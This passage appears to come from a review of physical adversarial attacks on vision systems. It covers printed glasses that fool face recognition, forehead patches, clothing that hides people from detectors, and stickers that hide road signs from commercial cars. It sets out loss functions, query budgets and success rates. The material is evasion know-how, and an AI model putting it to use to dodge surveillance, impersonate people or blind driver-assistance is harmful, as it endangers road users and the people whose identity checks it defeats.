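This value is 1 when the target comes first. If the target comes second with a score of 40 and the top score is 60, it is 2 × 60/40 = 3. If the target isn't among the three names, the reply can't guide the search, so the program tries to impersonate someone who is on the list, in the hope that the real target will appear along the way.

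The search succeeded in all three runs for each of four pairs of people, with averages of 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries. The free quota was 50,000 queries a month, so it would not have stopped the attack. However, this recogniser may have been unusually easy to fool. For one pair, the average of 25 queries equals the size of the swarm, which suggests that some of the random glasses worked before the search had improved them. Randomly coloured glasses were also enough for dodging in several photographs. The team tested these glasses only in image files and never printed them.

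### Glasses from a generator

The 2016 patterns did not look much like real eyewear. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained a generator network to design frames that look real and also fool the recogniser. They collected pictures of glasses from the web, kept 8,340 clean ones and transferred their colours and textures to a single frame shape. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell these designs from the generator's. At each training step, the generator's update combined two directions:

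$$g = \kappa\, g_{\text{real}} + (1-\kappa)\, g_{\text{fool}}$$

The first gradient makes the frames harder for the discriminator to distinguish from real ones, and the second makes the recogniser err. The program scales the two gradients to the same length before weighting them. With $\kappa = 0.25$, fooling the recogniser has three times the weight of looking real.

The researchers also made the target networks harder to fool. Ordinary-looking glasses had caused errors in 7.8% and 26.9% of tests on two networks built on VGG, an established design, so the researchers added pictures of people in glasses to the training data. This brought both error rates below 5%. Two networks built on OpenFace, a much smaller design, still made errors in 14% and 22% of such tests.

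Three wearers tried the printed glasses on all four networks while moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. On average, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames and impersonation in 68%, compared with 67% and 31% for the 2016 method. The impersonation figure is inflated, because when the glasses failed for one target the researchers picked another at random, up to four in one case. In 4 of the 12 final impersonations, no frame reached the system's confidence threshold.

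The new glasses also worked in a wider range of light, from roughly a dim corridor to a bright shop. The researchers measured how the printed colours changed with the light and included those changes in the training. Without this step, one wearer's average dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. Turning the head 10 degrees still roughly halved the odds of success against the VGG networks.

Some designs worked for many people. Working with image files, the researchers trained generators on 100 of the 143 enrolled people and chose ten pairs of glasses. At least one of the ten pairs dodged recognition for 92% of the other people on one network and 94% on the other, though a wearer would have to know which pair to put on.

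In the physical test, glasses that dodged a VGG network also dodged the matching OpenFace network in 44% to 52% of frames, but attacks transferred in the other direction in only 20% to 28%. Ordinary glasses already caused errors on the OpenFace networks, so the computed pattern probably doesn't account for all of the 44% to 52%.

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues left open how real their frames looked to people. In a later study, they showed 301 people in the United States flat pictures of frames and asked whether each design was real or made by an algorithm. Participants judged 61% of the real designs, 45% of the generator's designs for physical attacks, and 34% of the 2016 method's physical designs to be real. The best 14% of the generator's physical designs were judged real about as often as the better half of the real ones.

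An attacker could therefore pick a design that looks like ordinary eyewear. But participants saw drawings of the frames without a wearer, and the drawings were so crude that participants rejected 39% of the real designs. Wang, Liu and colleagues still criticise visible face patterns in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* for looking suspicious and being sensitive to their surroundings.

### How much the attacker has to know

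Most of these results assume that the attacker has the model's weights. *FACESEC* tested attacks made without them, using image files and systems that identify each face as one of 100 people. The attacks used a surrogate model built with the target's training photographs, its network architecture, both or neither. The table shows how many of 100 test photographs produced a dodging error when glasses were added.

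| Target network | Attacker knows neither | Training photographs only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

Knowing the architecture helps an attacker a lot, so systems built on a well-known public design are more vulnerable, even if the operator keeps the training data secret.

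Success also depended on the type of accessory. When the attacker had neither kind of knowledge, stickers on the cheeks and forehead succeeded in at most 5% of cases, although they covered about 20% of the picture. Cloth face masks with a coarse grid of colours succeeded in 26% to 30%. When 20 photographs had to share one universal pattern, face masks succeeded in 56% to 91% of cases, while glasses succeeded in 2% to 23% on four of the networks and 62% on FaceNet.

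Systems that compare feature vectors were easier to dodge. Glasses designed without knowledge of the target succeeded in 79% of cases on VGGFace and 54% on FaceNet. The greater ease is plausible because the attacker only has to push one similarity score below a threshold, whereas in a system that names people, another person's score has to exceed the wearer's. Part of the effect may also come from covering the area around the eyes, which thick ordinary frames would do too.

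The evidence for impersonation through a surrogate is weaker. *FACESEC*'s figures above are all for dodging. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) tested printed glasses made for three targets on one volunteer. The measured similarity to the targets stayed high after printing, but this doesn't show how often a system with a threshold would have accepted the volunteer. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested patches on systems that search for the same person across several cameras. In the black-box setting, its dodging patches lowered a standard score for ranking the correct matches from 72% to 0.4%, but its impersonation patches succeeded in only 27% of attempts on a set of celebrity faces.

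### Hats, stickers and forehead patches

An attacker who can query the target may not need a computed pattern. Wei and colleagues mapped where an ordinary sticker causes errors and also built an attack that chooses only the sticker's position and angle. The attack keeps a set of candidate placements, combines the better ones and searches for new ones near positions that have already worked. In one test on FaceNet, it succeeded on 76.3% of photographs with an average of 478 queries. Trying every position would have succeeded on 79.5%, but with more than 11,000 queries.

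Across three recognition models and two collections of faces, dodging succeeded on 43% to 82% of photographs and impersonation on 30% to 51%. The impersonation test was fairly easy because the target was always the person the system already ranked second.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues used other models to compute patterns for a hat and for glasses, then transferred them to the same three targets. The hats succeeded in 10% to 29% of cases and the glasses in 10% to 21%, which agrees fairly well with *FACESEC*'s figures. The sticker attack queried each target hundreds of times and the other two attacks made no queries, so these results don't show that ordinary stickers are better than computed patterns.

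Nine volunteers then wore the stickers on camera while changing the angle of their faces. The systems misidentified them in 82% to 98% of video frames. When the search did not account for how a sticker bends over a cheek or forehead, the range was 33% to 60%. The attack did not involve printing a computed pattern, so colour errors mattered little.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) made a grey forehead patch without using gradients. At each step, their program tries 32 random soft-edged blobs, adding each one separately to the current pattern, then gets the model's similarity score for each result and keeps the best one. After about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, the patch worked on people it had not been made for. They then tested the unchanged patch on FaceNet and SphereFace.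 The table shows how often each kind of patch pushed the wearer's similarity to their own photograph below the threshold, in image files from one collection.

| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Computed pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Another person's forehead, with no optimisation, was enough to dodge FaceNet in 68.2% of cases (second row). Most of the apparent transfer to FaceNet in the third row could therefore reflect how easily that model fails when someone changes the forehead. On ArcFace, the computed pattern clearly made the difference.

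Ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, indoors and in daylight. Kaznacheev and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they did not test a commercial system or try impersonation. They note that commercial services limit the rate of queries. Sending 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours at the 20 a minute that Microsoft's free tier allows, but about 17 minutes at the default paid rate of 10 a second, so the limit is mainly an inconvenience.

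### Phones and commercial cameras

RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, claims to have fooled face recognition in commercial products. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that its team computed a pattern from a photograph of each phone's owner, printed it and stuck it to a pair of glasses. A tester wearing the glasses unlocked 19 Android phones from five Chinese brands within 15 minutes, but failed to unlock an iPhone 11. The team also got through the identity checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in someone else's name.

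If the account is accurate, the attack worked on products people owned and enabled impersonation that could cost them money. But Kang's short news report doesn't include the number of attempts or testers. Kang also doesn't say whether a plain printed picture of the owner's eyes would have worked as well, so we can't tell how much the computed pattern contributed.

Independent tests found weak face locks on phones of that period. The security company IOActive (2022) tested five phones, made by Samsung, OnePlus, Vivo, Xiaomi and Nokia, and got past the face lock on each one for at least one participant. According to IOActive's white paper, all five relied on an ordinary single-lens selfie camera. The iPhone 11 also projects infrared dots to measure the shape of the face, which may be why it resisted RealAI's glasses. However, one phone is too small a sample to separate the effect of the sensor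 from other differences between iPhones and Android phones.

In a newer test, Leonenkova and Shumitskaya attacked a commercial face recognition camera with patches shown on a phone screen. They computed the patches on three public models, including ArcFace. Five volunteers, all enrolled users, held the phone near their mouths. Each tried five personal patches five times, for a total of 125 attempts per method. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48% of attempts with the basic patches and 56% with patches computed with a smoothness penalty, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods. The camera still recognised volunteers when the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern in the same place, so covering the mouth does not explain the result.

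The smoother patches did slightly better even though no printer was involved, but the difference is so small that it could be due to chance. The person dodged recognition by holding a phone in front of their face at a door that would normally have let them in. An authorised user has little reason to do that, and someone trying to avoid surveillance would look odd doing it.

### Liveness checks and depth sensors

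Many systems also check for a live person, mainly to catch someone holding up a photograph, playing a video or wearing a mask. Several of these checks don't help against printed glasses, because the wearer is alive and showing most of their real face.

*Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, a paper from the Black Hat security conference, describes systems that check for blinking, lip movement or the way a real head moves in front of a camera. These checks stop a paper photograph, though a video can defeat blink detection. Someone wearing glasses blinks and moves normally, so they should pass. Wei and colleagues kept their stickers off the eyes and mouth so that the wearer could pass such checks too.

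Most phones also check that the user's eyes are open and looking at the device. Someone wearing patterned frames passes this liveness check as long as the pattern stays on the frames. MacRumors' *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone* (2019) describes how researchers from Tencent put taped glasses on a phone's owner, who was playing an unconscious victim, and unlocked the phone. The face was the right one, so the glasses only had to get past the liveness check and needed no computed pattern.

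Some anti-spoofing checks examine surface texture for signs of paper, ink or a screen. Printed glasses are more vulnerable to these checks because the pattern is a print. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid recognition, says that anti-spoofing defences can detect flat accessories, and that such accessories are less effective against commercial systems.

A depth sensor easily rejects a flat photograph, but a person wearing adversarial glasses still has the depth profile of a human face. If the system uses depth only to check for a live person, the wearer should pass. If it also compares the face's shape with the enrolled user's, impersonation is harder because ink on the frames doesn't change the shape of the wearer's face. Infrared cameras may also hinder the attack, since two inks that differ in visible light can look alike in infrared.

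These checks mostly protect against impersonation, because a dodger who fails one still goes unrecognised. A depth comparison could make dodging easier by adding another test that the dodger can fail. Police or shops that search recorded video for a face usually can't ask the person to blink or look at the camera.

Attackers have responded to depth checks by changing the shape of the face as well as its colours. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes AT3D, a method that adjusts the settings of a 3D face model until its surface fools the recogniser. The attacker then 3D-prints the surface and wears it. According to *Face De-Identification*, such surfaces got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access-control systems in physical tests. They are harder to make than paper frames and much harder to wear past a guard without being noticed.

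The international standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC 30107, defines a presentation attack broadly as presenting something to the sensor in order to interfere with the system. This covers glasses made for dodging as well as impersonation, and *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists adversarial glasses among the tools for such attacks. But under the standard, errors are reported separately for each type of attack object, so a product that rejects every photograph and silicone mask in a test may never have been tested with adversarial glasses. The product also can't simply reject everyone with colourful frames, because the standard counts rejecting genuine users as an error too.

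An attacker who knows how the liveness check works can include it in the search. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses the theatre trick Pepper's ghost, in which a sheet of glass between the face and the camera reflects a second image over the first. The attack fooled five open-source recognition models and evaded software that looks for presentation attacks. The attacker has to stand behind a sheet of glass, so the method suits an unattended camera far better than a staffed checkpoint.

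## Hiding people, vehicles and road signs from object detectors

Many camera systems use object detectors instead of face recognition. A surveillance system may only need to find people or vehicles, and a driver-assistance system may only need to find road signs. To hide an object from these systems, an attacker has to remove its bounding box from the detector's output, rather than change the name assigned to a face.

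### One person, many boxes

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked YOLOv2, a fast and popular detector. YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. A picture of 416 × 416 pixels has a grid of 13 × 13 cells, which gives 845 candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a probability for each class and an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. The confidence that a box contains a person is its objectness score multiplied by its probability for "person".

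The program discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold $\theta$. Several of the remaining boxes usually fit the same person, so a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the strongest one and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. To hide a person, the attacker therefore needs

$$\max_{b \in B}\; p_{\text{obj}}(b)\,p_{\text{person}}(b) < \theta$$

where $B$ contains every candidate box that fits the person.

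Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and three boxes fit the person, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Normally the detector keeps only the 0.9 box and deletes the other two. If a patch lowers the first two confidences to 0.1 and 0.2, the 0.5 box becomes the strongest, so the detector keeps it and still detects a person. An appearing attack is easier in this respect, because it needs only one box above the threshold.

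YOLO detectors locate and classify objects in one pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. Researchers score both kinds by recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. Average precision (AP) combines the two over a range of thresholds, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP across all classes.

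### A cardboard square that hides a person

Early attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People vary much more in clothing, build and pose. Thys and colleagues wanted one universal patch, about 40 centimetres square, that would hide anyone who held it in front of their body. Their search minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

The last term, $L_{\text{obj}}$, is the highest objectness score in the picture. Because it is a maximum, each step lowers whichever box is currently the strongest, and once that box has dropped far enough, the next one takes its place. $L_{\text{tv}}$ is the smoothness penalty that Sharif and colleagues used for their glasses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the other two terms. The printing penalty is

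$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p}\,\min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

where $p$ runs over the patch's pixels and $C$ is a set of printable colours. It counts only the distance to the nearest printable colour, which avoids the weakness of Sharif and colleagues' product of distances.

The search first runs the detector on ordinary photographs to find the people in them. It then pastes the current patch onto the middle of each person, with random changes of size, brightness and contrast, some noise, and a rotation of up to 20 degrees. It runs the detector again, adjusts the patch's pixels and repeats. Nobody has to label the photographs, so an attacker could use footage from the place they want to enter. Thys and colleagues expected such footage to work better than a general collection of photographs, but didn't test this.

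They compared three versions of the detection term, which lowered the objectness score, the "person" class score, or the product of the two. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv2 still found in test photographs at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the "person" share | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower the product | 39.3% |
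| Computed to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The first row shows 100% because Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own output on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers, so any people it missed there were not counted. The random patch hid 13% of people, so about 61 percentage points of the best patch's effect came from its computed pattern.

Lowering the "person" share probably had so little effect because it tends to make the detector assign the person to another class. One patch made with the product version resembled a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. Such a patch is less useful against a detector that was not trained to recognize teddy bears.

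Most of the remaining failures occurred when the patch was away from the middle of the body. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch. They report that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but give no success rate. The patch didn't transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### Clothes that work from more than one side

Thys and colleagues thought that a good simulation of cloth would make it possible to put such a pattern on a T-shirt. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with printed shirts designed to allow for folds. But the shirts worked much less well when the wearer turned, because a single print on the chest faces one way. This limits their use against surveillance cameras, since someone walking past can't choose which side the camera records.

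One remedy is to cover more of the body. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes Universal Physical Camouflage, a method that computes several patches against Faster R-CNN, including ones for the face, arms and legs.

Another is to cover the cloth with copies of one small tile. The search then has to make every visible piece of the cloth effective, wherever the camera's view happens to begin and end. Let $W_u(\delta)$ be a window cut at a random offset $u$ from cloth covered with copies of the tile $\delta$. The designer can minimise

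$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u,\tau}\big[L_{\text{obj}}\big(A(W_u(\delta),x,\tau)\big)\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the window onto the people in photograph $x$ with a random change of view $\tau$. A window that runs off the right edge of one tile continues at the left edge of the next, so the pattern has no beginning or end that the wearer must line up with the camera.

A tiled pattern also helps with manufacture because it survives the cutting of the fabric, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). The exact size of the tiles is critical, because a distant camera blurs small tiles into an even colour, while very large ones leave only a fragment in view.

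Other clothes are designed to make a detector mislabel the wearer rather than miss them. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* mentions the Manifesto Collection from the Italian company Capable, which is meant to make software classify the wearer as a dog, a zebra or a giraffe. The detector would still draw a box around the wearer, so this only helps against a system that ignores animals.

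### Objects that the patch does not touch

Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to report their toaster sticker and still detect the objects next to it. A patch worn on the chest is different because it changes the pixels of the person it is meant to hide.

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) tried to build a patch that would suppress detection of every object in a scene. An earlier method, DPatch, had a similar aim. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) explains that DPatch kept the patch in the top left corner, away from the objects. But DPatch didn't clip pixel values to the range of real colours, so its patches weren't valid images. When Lee and Kolter added clipping, DPatch performed only slightly better than a random image.

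They blame DPatch's objective, which is to make the detector report one object, located at the patch. A single grid cell then dominates the loss, so the loss can be low when the detector reports the patch with high confidence but still finds everything else. Brown and colleagues had predicted roughly this.

Lee and Kolter dropped the false target and raised the loss for the correct answer:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,\tau}\big[L(A(\delta,x,\ell,\tau),\,y)\big]$$

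Here $y$ lists the box and class of every real object in the photograph. Every grid cell that overlaps a real object contributes to this loss, so the loss is highest when the detector misses every object. Each update moves the pixels by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips them to valid colours.

They tested the patch on YOLOv3 with photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They placed it at random positions in images of 416 by 416 pixels. The patch measured 80 to 120 pixels on a side, or about 4% to 8% of the image's area. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) at three confidence thresholds, with clipped patches.

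| Threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

The paper's conclusion describes a fall from 55.4 to single digits, but this compares the starting value in the first row with the result in the last row, which uses a different threshold. When the threshold is held constant, the fall is still very large, from 55.4 to 13.8 or from 40.9 to 7.2.

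Only part of the drop comes from the pattern. The patches were placed at random and sometimes covered objects. Clipped DPatch did little better than a random image, so almost any patch of this size probably lowers YOLOv3's score by about 15 points. The computed pattern accounts for the other 26 or so at the lowest threshold. It contained stripes like a zebra's and drew most of the candidate boxes.

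A webcam demonstration gives more direct evidence that the patch affects objects it doesn't touch. Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it up beside objects, and YOLOv3 stopped detecting them, even when the objects were moving. The effect was weaker on objects farther from the patch. With the patch at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant objects, and it failed against the most confident detections. They don't report how often the attack worked.

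Whether a patch affects the rest of the scene depends largely on what its designer optimised it for. It seems reasonable to predict that a patch that only imitates an object will not affect detections elsewhere, but this prediction fails for a patch designed to suppress detections. It also fails for Lovisotto and colleagues' corner patch against DETR, which relied on the model's attention.

Lee and Kolter suggested that a sign on the pavement might hide every pedestrian and car from a self-driving vehicle, but they didn't try it outdoors. A similar idea failed in a later test. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes patches that caused many false detections when added digitally to overhead images. The researchers expected a printed patch to do the same and to suppress detections of nearby objects. They fixed one,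 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They had thought it might stop working above a certain height, but they found no frame in which it worked at any height. A phone photograph of the Jeep with several printed patches also showed no false detections on the patches.

### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers on road signs to fool classifiers they had trained themselves. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks also work on commercially available cars. They chose three hiding attacks that their inventors had shown to transfer between models in physical tests: RP₂ (Eykholt and colleagues' method, extended to detectors), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022).

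Nobody had published the code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. In the original settings, their versions worked about as well as the originals or better, with success rates of 60.5% (originally 63.5%), 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% (originally 98.8%). They then computed stickers on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without access to the cars' software.

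The four cars came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from model years 2023 or 2024. Wang and colleagues don't reveal which four, or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates for each pair, there were 30 combinations.

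They put the signs on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons and drove each car towards them at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres away. Each drive counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it or a speed limit on passing it. The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every drive. The signs were temporary, so they could not have been on a stored map.

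The table shows the number of successes in three drives, and how often the original researchers had reported that each attack transferred.

| Attack | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit | Transfer in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
| RP₂ | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
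| SIB | YOLOv5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |

Twenty-eight combinations had no effect and two worked on every drive. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The figures aren't quite comparable, because earlier researchers mostly counted single frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. A sticker that hides a sign in half of all frames may never hide it for a whole drive.

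Even so, success on research models did not reliably predict success on cars. FTE had by far the best transfer rate but failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling one unnamed commercial car. RP₂ had the worst rate but produced one of the two successes. Both successes involved stop signs on the same car. None of the six stickers worked against that car's speed-limit recognition. Wang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference because the software is closed. They told the manufacturers what they had found.

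Three drives per combination is a small sample. A sticker that worked on only 37% of drives would still succeed on all three in about one test in 20, and one that worked on 63% would fail on all three equally often. More drives would have taken so long that the light changed. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts all sales of all five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

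### Signs that stay in the car's memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that what a car does after it detects a sign was part of the explanation. They parked each car, showed it a real sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had stood. On every drive, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed that place, while Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds.

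With such a memory, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. One failure is enough to ruin it. An appearing attack only has to work once. If there are $m$ independent moments, and the attack works at moment $j$ with probability $h_j$ (hiding) or $a_j$ (appearing), then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1 - a_j)$$

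Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each one hides it at all ten with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. To hide the sign throughout on 90% of drives, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99% at each moment. An appearing attack has to work only once, so a success rate of just 10% at each moment gives it an overall success probability of $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

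The number of moments depends on the distance $d$ over which the car can detect the sign, its speed $v$, and the time $t$ it needs to store one:

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

Wang and colleagues' examples use two to five moments. With five, an attack that has a 50% chance of working at each moment hides a real sign on 3% of drives or makes a false one appear on 97%.

The formula also suggests that the car-park tests were unusually hard for the attacker. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. If the car needs one second to store a sign, the attack must hide the sign 22 times in a row, and an attack that works 90% of the time at each attempt would succeed on about 10% of drives. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers the same distance in less than four seconds, and the attack would succeed on about 67% of drives.

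To see how the memory affects published attacks, Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs outdoors and ran the footage through the models they had computed the stickers for. They measured how often each sticker hid the sign in each range of distance, then calculated the success rate over a car's whole approach to the sign, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of up to one second.

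| Distance from the sign | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average of the six ranges | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but this is of little use if the car detects the sign at 10 metres and stores it. On six other models, the stickers' average success rate was 39.1% measured by distance and 12.6% measured over a whole approach.

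That 12.6% is fairly close to the 6.67% from the real cars, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the failures. But the results for individual cars don't fit this explanation well, because Car 1 resisted every sticker without such memory, while Car 2 had it and was the only car that any sticker fooled. Poor transfer must have caused at least the failures on Car 1, and may have caused most of the others.

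The calculation also assumes that the moments are independent, which they probably aren't. Two frames taken a fraction of a second apart look much alike, so a sticker that works in one is likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, a sticker works either for the whole drive or not at all, and a 90% chance at each moment means 90% overall. Appearing attacks would then lose their advantage, because a 10% chance at each moment would mean only 10% overall. The true values probably lie between this extreme and full independence. On the cars, every combination worked on all three drives or on none, so the results of repeated drives were clearly not independent.

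Even with this uncertainty, the memory makes appearing attacks look more dangerous than hiding attacks. In single frames, SIB's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as its appearing attack on the model it was made for. But over a whole approach, the calculated success rates on that model were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing, and on other models they were 12.4% and 64.2%. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the figures for appearing attacks are unconfirmed on any car. The memory test does show that showing a real stop sign for one second is enough, so an attacker who doesn't mind people seeing a stop sign could hold one up.

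Memory also makes refinements to an attack less valuable. One design divides a false sign into an inner pattern for short distances and an outer one for long distances. This raised the share of frames in which the attack succeeded by 22 percentage points, but raised the calculated success rate over a whole approach to the sign only from 98.2% to 100%.

### A wrapped car and a Flock camera

In August 2026, two projects that used patterns against detectors outside the laboratory made the news. One was noRecognition, by the American security researcher Bill Swearingen, and its best-known target was a Flock camera. Flock's cameras read number plates and record a vehicle's make, colour, damage and other details. Flock says more than 5,000 American communities use its products, according to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*.

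At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August, Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in vinyl with a computed pattern. He said a Flock camera recorded the car driving past but did not identify it as a vehicle. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) cautioned that this was a single test. Swearingen hadn't published the camera's logs, and nobody had checked the result independently.

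A few weeks later, the car channel Donut Media, which had worked with Swearingen, released a video with a more mixed result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera detected the unwrapped car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. With the pattern on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well.

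Swearingen says that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern may have needed to lower the score by only about 15 points. The threshold comes from Swearingen rather than Flock, and neither of the two Carscoops articles quotes a response from the company.

The experiment didn't test the same Yaris with the same camera in a plain vinyl wrap that covered the windows, so we can't tell how much the computed pattern contributed. Windows are a large part of what makes a car look like a car, so covering them with vinyl of any colour might have lowered the camera's confidence. Random patches weakened detection somewhat in nearly every experiment that included them. A car with covered windows is also unsafe to drive, and people would notice it at once.

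### What noRecognition tested by computer

The demonstration drew on 31.7 million digital tests on 11 models. Swearingen began by attacking one open-source detector at a time, then trained a second model to generate patterns and improve them based on the detectors' responses. According to TechSpot, he claims to have produced patterns that defeat all 11 models, though not necessarily a single pattern that defeats them all. He told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model is "a solved problem" for him and that he is still looking for a pattern that works on many.

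Assodigitale reports that the project's tests were white-box, with Swearingen having full access to the models' weights, and that they simulated the printing and the camera. By the project's own figures, the best patterns hid a person in 90% of cases on YOLOv5 and in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%) on a detector extracted from a real surveillance camera. The second figure is probably more useful because it comes from software that someone has installed. But earlier experiments with printed patterns give good reason to expect a lower rate on cloth.

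The link to particular companies is weaker still. News reports say that the 11 models include software associated with Flock's plate readers, Axon's police body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The only detailed list is in *DarkCogswell* (2026), an article on the amateur-radio site hamradio.my, which isn't a strong source. The list has five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models, nearly all public. If it is right, none of the 11 is a dedicated vehicle detector, so the millions of tests provide little evidence about whether a wrapped car would evade detection. A company may also use a public design with its own weights, and Wang and colleagues' results show that attacks can transfer unreliably to closed products.

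The same article says that the project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, tests it on people who weren't part of the search, and reports the worst camera angle. These are the right precautions, and better than those in many academic papers. But the article doesn't say how often the black garment hid the person in the tests that produced the 61.7% figure, so it's unclear how much of that figure is due to the pattern itself.

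Swearingen is selling clothes, but the only public physical test concerns the car. A Kickstarter campaign with a goal of $5,000 raised more than $40,000 for T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters, each with a pattern generated for one buyer. Because every garment is different, a successful test of one shirt would not show that another works.

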